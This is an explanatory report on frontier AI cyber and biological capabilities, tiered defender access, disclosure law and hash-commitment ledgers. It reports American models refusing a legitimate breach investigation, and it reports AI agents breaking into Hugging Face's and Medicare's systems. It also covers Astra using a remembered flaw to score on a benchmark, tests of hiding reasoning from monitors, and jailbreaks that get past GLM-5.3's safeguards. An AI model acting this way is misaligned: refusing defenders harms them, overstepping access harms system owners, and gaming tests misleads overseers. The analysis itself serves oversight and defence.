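OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reserves some models and abilities for approved defenders. On 12 May, OpenAI unveiled Daybreak, which built on the programme by adding tools for finding, checking and fixing flaws, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls Daybreak more open than Anthropic's restricted approach to Mythos, though still carefully controlled. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that about 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including police and defence bodies, had approval by September.

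In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for organisations whose authorised work includes building exploits or testing systems by attacking them, and offers models trained for that work.

The tiers differ because OpenAI has two kinds of safeguard. A separate system screens requests before the model acts on them, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. Blue removes the screening but leaves the model's refusals, while Red provides a model that refuses much less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

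| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue's low figure shows that approval for Red matters far more than approval for Blue when someone wants help with an attack. The test covers little of what an ordinary defender does, so Blue may still be useful.

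OpenAI checks applicants' identities, limits what they may use the models for, makes them sign legal statements and monitors their accounts. Since 1 September, individuals have also needed a physical security key to log in, which makes accounts harder to steal. Security companies can build GPT-5.5 into their products through a partner scheme. Their customers benefit from the model, but only the partners can use it directly, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

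OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and reported them to Google. It also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a machine.

As with an embargo, each additional user adds some risk. An approved user could misuse the model, or someone could steal the user's account. OpenAI can close an account, but it can't retrieve a stolen model. The model can also cause harm by itself. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman describes an incident in which a group of AI agents broke through the company's research systems and into Hugging Face's. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved, but the company now urges Daybreak users to keep such agents away from the open internet and their most sensitive systems.

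### A race with unequal steps

Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical game to work out when early access helps. The lab moves first and can release a new model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers get it. A defender and an attacker then race over the same flaws, and each can attempt one step a week.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week until users are protected. After the patch comes out, the attacker can also derive an exploit from it. A better model makes each of these steps more likely to succeed in a given week.

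The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success, so a step with a 20% chance takes five weeks on average. For Opus 4.6, Landolt and colleagues put the attacker's weekly chances at 22% for finding a flaw and 14% for writing an exploit, so the attacker needs about 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks. The defender needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.29 weeks, plus a week to release the patch, or about 13.2 weeks in total. The table shows the same calculation for Mythos Preview and for a defender who gets that model first.

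| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model saves the defender three weeks and the attacker more than four and a half weeks, so the defender falls further behind. The defender gets ahead only when the attacker still has the old model. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable their models are.

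The full game also includes the damage from repeated attacks and a choice for each side of which flaw to work on. One unit of loss is roughly the damage from a week of attacks on one flaw before anyone has installed the patch.

| Who has which model | Defender's loss | Attack frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o, from 2024 | 13.79 | 0.27 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 13.22 | 0.34 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker is a generation behind | 9.47 | 0.26 |

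Years of progress barely reduced the defender's loss when attackers and defenders shared it equally, while a one-generation lead for defenders cut the loss by more than a quarter. But maintaining this lead means delaying the public release, which costs the lab money and keeps the model from other users. Landolt and colleagues set the penalty for delay at 0.05 units a week. At that rate, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when there were two flaws. It reduced the defender's loss by 3.48 units, against a delay penalty of 1.2. With only one flaw, the best head start was about 12 weeks.

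### How far to trust the model

Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the chances of success in the game from published tests. They then varied these estimates to reflect the simulated experts' disagreements and found that some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on which two models they compared. Because one model played all five experts, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

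The attacker's advantage also depends on these estimates. With the rates for GPT-4o, the defender in the calculation above releases a patch after about 35 weeks, and the attacker finishes an exploit after 39. The defender can therefore finish first despite having more steps to complete. The attacker moves ahead with later models because the panel thought those models had improved most at writing exploits.

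In a zero-sum game, the defender almost inevitably benefits from getting better tools while the attacker's stay the same. The game could be more useful for judging whether that benefit is worth the delay, but the downside of delay is the number with the least evidence. Landolt and colleagues couldn't find public data on it, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start comes out best. They therefore present their result as support for early access, not as a precise number of weeks.

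Other assumptions favour the defender. In the game, the defender can see how far the attacker has got with each flaw and work on the most urgent one, but real defenders rarely know the attacker's progress. The game also has no leaks, so the attacker stays exactly one generation behind until the lab decides otherwise. In practice, a thief, a dishonest partner or a rival lab could end the head start at any time.

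The game may also underestimate how quickly attackers can use a patch. It gives an attacker with Mythos Preview a 29% chance each week of turning a patch into an exploit, so doing so takes more than three weeks on average. After the PaperCut disclosure, researchers did this within a day. If attackers are that fast, they can strike during most of the nine weeks when users are installing the update, even if the defender released it first. A head start would still prevent attacks before the patch, but it would do less to protect people who update slowly.

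### How long does the lead last?

A lead over the general public ends when anyone can download a comparable model. The best evidence comes from tests of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI tested one of them, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

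AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations, and none of the simulated networks had defenders. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lead had shrunk.

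Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. A study summarised by 4o4 AI estimated that an earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Brockman wrote in August that open-weight models were only a few months behind.

None of these tests shows how long it takes to match a sudden jump like Mythos Preview. The closest available evidence is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The downloadable version was therefore due four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

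In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was over. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. They acknowledged that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

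Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. But outside tests also rank GLM-5.3 highly, though below the best closed models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Defenders with the newest models therefore still had a lead, but attackers no longer needed those models to build some working exploits.

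Developers of open-weight models can try to extend defenders' lead by limiting what their models learn. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. The model's skill at exploiting them improved more than the company had intended, and its score on ExploitBench more than doubled, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so removing the material undid less than a fifth of the improvement, and anyone who downloads the model could try to train it on what Moonshot left out.

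Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead over open-weight models in 2026. A hostile state with its own advanced models may be less far behind. The lead may also have been smaller from the start than the release dates suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports the objection that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Anthropic accepts that public models find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

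Landolt and colleagues' rates give a rough idea of what defenders can do in that time. With Mythos Preview, a defender needs about 10 weeks to release a patch for one flaw, and users need another nine weeks to install it. A seven-month lead is long enough for both. A four-month lead leaves about seven weeks for installation, enough for roughly 80% of users to install the patch. A defender who gets access two months into a four-month lead would, on average, still be preparing the patch when the lead ends.

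### Who gets the head start?

Most of Glasswing's early partners were large organisations, so the companies that already had the best security teams also got the new tool early. The argument for starting with them is that many other people depend on their software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, all its users benefit. But a water company also has its own equipment, settings and old programs, which Mozilla won't check.

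Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that operators of essential services have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. In September OpenAI pledged $1 billion over six months to help such operators, along with local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the pledge consists of credits, access and training, not cash. Credits lower the price of the model but don't pay for an engineer to install the fixes. The offer came after GLM-5.3, so these organisations missed most of the head start that Glasswing's partners had.

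Outsiders also can't easily judge who gets access and why. Anthropic's May update describes what its partners do but gives no criteria for choosing among similar organisations. OpenAI's August announcement lists its checks on applicants but doesn't give the number refused or a way to appeal. IBBIS does better with the withheld biological data, since rejected applicants get the reasons and can dispute them. A lab can't publish every detail of its checks without helping impostors, but it could publish its criteria and how long decisions take.

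The criteria for early notice that OpenAI proposed after the PHP disclosure would be a good start. They include an organisation's role in protecting others, so they would put a small maintainer of widely used code ahead of many large companies. They would also allow questions about what an applicant might do with the model besides defence. OpenAI now approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price, which is simple and predictable. But some police and intelligence agencies also break into computers, so being a government body isn't proof of a defensive purpose.

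Restrictions can also stop defenders from getting help when they need it. Hugging Face reportedly turned to GLM-5.2 while investigating a breach because American models refused its requests. Investigating an attack means handling the attacker's code, which can look a lot like preparing an attack. Daybreak Blue is meant to cover this work, and Brockman advises companies to get approval before they have an emergency. That advice suits companies with a security team, but many small organisations won't think of it until they are under attack. A lab could offer them a fast, temporary form of approval. Until one does, an open-weight model is a useful backup for defenders, although it also helps attackers.

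### Using the lead for repairs

A head start is wasted if defenders find flaws but don't fix them. By May, some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Patching was faster where companies could fix their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

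When Landolt and colleagues varied each ability in their game in turn, the defender's skill at writing and testing patches had the largest effect on how often attacks succeeded. If a lab wants early access to protect people, it should therefore help defenders fix flaws as well as find them. Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme behind the PHP discovery, tries to do this by paying outside researchers to check findings and prepare fixes. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that maintainers had accepted 458 of the 661 patches the programme produced.

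Even an accepted patch protects nobody until it is running. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, the company put more than 250 people to work securing its own systems, and they dealt with 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Later checks showed that some fixes were in the company's code but not on all its machines. OpenAI now tests fixes again after installation. Partners in an early-access programme could also report the results of such tests, since the number of flaws they found doesn't show how many they have fixed.

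## What do AI labs report, and to whom?

A lab usually learns that a model is dangerous from its own tests, weeks or months before outsiders can use the model. The largest labs have published safety frameworks for this situation, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each defines abilities that could lead to severe harm, sets thresholds for them, and commits the lab to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. These rules mostly cover what the lab does with its own model. Whom the lab tells, and how soon, depends on habit, contracts and law.

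### One finding, from test to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model it was testing, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the goal.

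At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. On 1 September it confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It released Astra with a system card two days later.

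The August announcement gave the public 27 days' notice, whereas a system card normally comes out with the model. But it disclosed only that the danger existed and how severe it was. It listed what OpenAI was doing and offered no advice to anyone else. A water company that read it would have learned that it might face a more capable attacker, but not when, or which of its systems to protect first.

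OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a second test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

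OpenAI handled these flaws through ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It reported them to the maintainers, along with patches that Astra had written. Because some systems might still be unpatched, it withheld the products' names and the details of how the exploits worked.

The security firm Irregular also tested Astra before release. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra defeat two hardened targets.

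The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents and the testers may have meant different things by "hardened". But the disagreement concerns the ability that defines the Critical level, and readers can't resolve it without knowing which products OpenAI used. The finding is still fairly credible, because OpenAI had little to gain from a rating that delayed its product.

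The card also acknowledges that one score was misleading. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Chrome's code, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then used a different one it remembered from training. OpenAI therefore wrote a newer version of the test, using flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on that version too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

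### How the labs' reports compare

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between known biological threats and new ones. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and its "Critical" level includes helping an expert create a new one. Anthropic's CB-1 level concerns known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Readers who see only a model's level can miss a lot of uncertainty. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

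Both labs now rate their models in these terms at every major release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates its newest models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 came out the same month. It covers biological threats and cybersecurity and includes a report by METR, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

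Anthropic also publishes a document that isn't tied to a model release. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on unreleased models and another on what the company redacts. Covering unreleased models matters because a lab may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and outsiders have no system card to read during that time.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each danger threshold so that it has time to respond. It publishes a short model card and a separate report on its framework. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, which several newer models have since followed, Google DeepMind said the model had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older cybersecurity test but hadn't solved any of the 13 in a newer test from start to finish. It concluded that the model hadn't reached the danger threshold.

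Labs are more secretive about biology than about software. OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, to test Astra's safeguards. It showed them to selected outside reviewers but published none, saying they could be information hazards. It also keeps an internal report on its safeguards and publishes only a summary.

Labs keep some details secret to protect the tests themselves, since a model may have memorised anything published. For the November card, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model to predict what the experiments would show, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If OpenAI published the questions and answers, it would have to find new ones for the next model.

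### What a biological test score means

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra belonged at the High level, and compared its scores with those of human experts. For three tests, the threshold is roughly the score that only the best fifth of experts reached. For the fourth, a test of hands-on knowledge, it is the score the experts got as a group when their most common answer to each question was used.

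| What the test covers | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology laboratories | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because Astra may know the answers to some of the dangerous questions it refuses. The third test has 60 questions, so Astra's 63.3% is 38 correct answers, and its adjusted 90% includes OpenAI's credit for 16 questions it refused. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both adjusted scores are above the threshold, but the unadjusted score is well below it.

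Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level. The tests mostly measure how well it predicts the way changes to proteins or viruses affect what they do. The thresholds are rough; OpenAI says they were difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

None of these tests measures uplift, because none involves a person trying to do something with the model's help. The best direct evidence comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. The investigators didn't know who was in which group.

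| Result | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The percentages in the first row correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, far too few to show a difference either way. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study therefore rules out a very large effect of mid-2025 models on a typical task, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

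The results of an earlier Anthropic trial, reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, looked much more alarming. Participants spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for plans written with only the internet. Language models are best at the planning part of the job, so this trial probably overstates how much the model would help someone carry out the plan.

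Both studies used models that were more than a year old when Astra came out. A laboratory trial takes months to organise, run and analyse, and by then the developer has usually released a better model. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and it says that further laboratory studies may change this conclusion. That is sensible, but it means the public rating rests mainly on question-and-answer tests.

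### What outside testers can change

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, the November model, shows how a private report can help, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
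| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary and the full report |

SecureBio asked the model for help getting dangerous DNA orders past sequence screening. OpenAI had turned off the separate biological filters in one early version, leaving only the model's own refusals. That version refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a version that refused every request. Versions with all safeguards on had always refused, so ordinary users would probably have been protected anyway. But an attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI may turn them off for approved researchers.

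This resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, with the lab as the vendor. It worked because the weakness was in the model's safeguards, which OpenAI could change in a week.

Outside testers depend on the lab for time and access. The UK's AISI examined whether Astra could hide its reasoning from monitors, according to OpenAI. AISI couldn't complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent, and it had limited time for the rest. On long simulated cyberattacks, OpenAI's system also failed to supply up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that AISI had intended to use. When a card lists an outside tester, readers therefore also need the tester's own account of what it was able to examine.

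### Telling governments first

Governments sometimes learn of a model's capabilities before the public does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before a June 2026 launch. At the government's request, OpenAI began the launch with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were.

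The same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes these events and concludes that the US has a licensing system in practice.

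The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. There are good reasons to keep test questions and results secret, but much weaker reasons to hide the procedure. Without knowing the procedure, outsiders can't tell what result would lead officials to delay a model, or whether an agency that learns of a new ability warns the hospitals and utilities at risk. Labs may also tell the government less if it could respond by pulling their product from the market.

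### Misuse reports, rival labs and outside researchers

Labs publish threat reports about people who have misused their models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, then spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. Such notifications are one of the few ways labs' findings go directly to the people under attack. Everyone else had to wait for the November report, a narrative account that security researchers complained lacked technical traces, such as internet addresses, that they could have searched for in their own logs.

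A threat report comes after an attack has begun. When labs find a dangerous capability before then, they can tell each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help a lab check its own model for a problem that a rival has found. But few members run hospitals or power stations, and the public can't see how much the members share.

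Labs also need outsiders to tell them about flaws in their models' safeguards. They take reports by email, pay rewards for some kinds of flaw and hire firms to look for flaws. OpenAI had four private firms search Astra for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and says the firms found none serious enough to meet its criteria.

Researchers whom a lab hasn't invited to test its models have a harder time reporting flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a centre to pass reports to every affected company. The centre would be useful because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models.

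### What the law requires

Three sets of rules make large AI developers report some of their findings about dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, and its final text largely follows California's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

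| Rules | A danger found before harm | An incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment with each new model, and normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use every three months | The same office within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
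| RAISE Act | The developer publishes its safety framework | The state within 72 hours |
| EU code | The developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market | The AI Office, and national authorities where relevant, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

The fast deadlines are for incidents. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already come about. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers must report this even if nobody has been hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

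A dangerous ability found in testing isn't an incident, so labs include it in their slower, scheduled reports. No incident deadline would have applied to the Astra finding, because on 6 August nobody had been harmed and the model hadn't escaped anyone's control. The EU code would have required a report by about 3 September, when Astra went on the market. In California, OpenAI could have waited for its next quarterly summary or for the release. It chose to announce the finding within a day, but another lab could lawfully have said nothing for weeks.

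Extending the 72-hour deadline to test results would be difficult, because abilities come in degrees and labs run tests constantly. A workable rule could start the 72 hours when a lab formally decides that a model has reached a threshold in the lab's own framework, or that it can't rule this out. But a lab could then avoid reporting by setting its thresholds high or putting off the decision.

These rules also don't require the authorities to warn anyone. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which encourages frank reporting and keeps details from attackers. The Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to other agencies. Officials decide whether a hospital or a software maintainer hears about it.

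### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

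In OpenAI's defense, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Few companies volunteer so much about their own failures. How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay in warning Australia also depends on when it discovered the breach.

Even so, publishing a list months later is no substitute for telling the victim. The people running the portal needed to check what the agent had read, close the way in and look for other intruders who had used it. A short private message in June would have been enough for them to start, but the laws described above wouldn't have guaranteed one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act direct incident reports to American authorities, and the EU code to European ones. If an AI agent enters a foreign government's system, that government has to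 rely on the company's judgment or on its own data-protection and computer-crime laws.

### The dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

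Part of the dispute concerns the evaluator METR. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety within the company.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A lab has good reasons to control sensitive information, because a careless message could expose an unpatched flaw or a weakness in its safeguards. But an evaluator often needs to hear things that the lab's managers haven't thought of or would rather not mention. If staff believe an informal conversation could get them fired, they will pass on only what the company has approved, and the outside test becomes less independent.

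SB 53 protects safety staff who have good reason to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, but the list doesn't include outside evaluators. Labs and evaluators could fill this gap by stating in their contracts which staff may speak to the evaluator, about what, and through which secure channel, so that staff know the limits in advance.

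### Why defenders hear so little

Defenders hear from labs mainly when a model has found a specific flaw in their code or when someone has already attacked them. Otherwise, they mostly depend on documents written for other readers. Astra's card covers dozens of tests and is meant to justify a release decision. An operator would have to search through it to learn, for instance, that Astra could break into browsers and operating systems but got past only one of the three network filters in another of OpenAI's tests.

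The card does contain some practical information for security teams. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof of concept from users with ordinary access, and 92% from users approved for Daybreak Blue. But at launch OpenAI offered Daybreak Blue to only a limited set of organisations, so most defenders couldn't use it yet.

The gap is wider in biology. When SecureBio tested Astra without its safeguards, the model scored higher at evading DNA screening than any other model the group had tested. One of its answers was the first to get full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would work efficiently or reliably in practice. OpenAI's card describes reporting software flaws to maintainers, but doesn't mention reporting the biology findings to the companies that make DNA or the screening tools. SecureBio or OpenAI may have told them privately. If so, neither the card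 nor SecureBio's later post describes how, so other labs can't follow their example.

Labs have some reason to be vague, because an early, detailed warning could show attackers what to try, alarm customers and reveal plans to competitors. But OpenAI had already said publicly on 7 August that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems, so a page of advice for operators would have given attackers little more information. It could have included the broad kinds of software most at risk, an approximate release date and the protections to put in place first. It would have been most useful to organisations with no security team to read a system card.

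## Can a finding be proved without being revealed?

In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI asked people to believe in a danger about four weeks before they could see any evidence. Most people with a dangerous finding face the same difficulty. Defenders may ignore a warning without evidence, but the most convincing evidence is a working exploit, which attackers also want.

Researchers usually show the evidence only to a few trusted people, such as the firms that check Anthropic's findings or the committee that controls access to Microsoft's protein data. Everyone else has to take their word for it. Cryptography can reduce the need for trust, but it often proves less than it seems to.

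### Sealing a report with a fingerprint

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint, and the same document always produces the same fingerprint. A finder can publish the fingerprint now and the document later. This is called a hash commitment because the finder can't change the document in between without anyone noticing.

In a toy version, a finder who knows of a flaw in a program's login page writes the report LOGIN and turns it into a number. The finder numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts with the first letter's number. For each further letter, the finder multiplies the total by 7, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last three digits. The total goes from 12 to 99, 700, 909 and finally 377, which the finder publishes. Months later the finder publishes the word LOGIN, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the finder claimed instead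 to have known about a flaw in the printing code, the word PRINT would give 149, which doesn't match.

The toy example has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so it is easy to find another word that gives 377. SHA-3-512, which Anthropic uses for its findings, gives a fingerprint 512 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint, or to work backwards from a fingerprint to the document.

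Even a perfect hash function can't hide a report that people can guess. If the program has only three parts, an attacker can work out the fingerprints of LOGIN, PRINT and EMAIL (377, 149 and 588) and see which one the finder published. Adding random letters makes this harder. LOGINQX gives 616, and the attacker would now have to try 676 two-letter endings for each word. Real systems use a random value so long that nobody could try every possibility. The finder reveals that value along with the report.

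Anthropic's public ledger of fingerprints had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each fingerprint covers a document that includes the project's name, the flaw's location, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. Anthropic doesn't mention adding a random value for secrecy. Guessing a whole document would still be very hard, because an outsider would have to match every character of the description, and each finding has an identifier that ends in eight apparently random characters.

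| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The fingerprint and a commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the kind of flaw and normally the full document, so anyone can check the fingerprint |

A matching fingerprint proves that the document existed in exactly that form when Anthropic published the fingerprint. It doesn't prove the commitment date, which Anthropic takes from its own records and says can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint. An outsider who wants firm evidence of timing has to save a copy of the ledger.

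A match also doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, since someone can make a fingerprint of an invented flaw. Evidence that a flaw is real and serious comes from the outside firms, the maintainers and the patches. But the ledger does make exaggeration easier to catch, because if a firm later changes its severity rating, the finding's page shows the new rating next to the sealed one.

Someone could also cheat by committing to many contradictory claims and revealing only those that turned out right. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a fingerprint, so withdrawn entries stay visible. But an entry withdrawn before its details came out shows only a fingerprint and a date, so outsiders can count these withdrawals but can't learn what was wrong.

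### Proving an exploit without showing it

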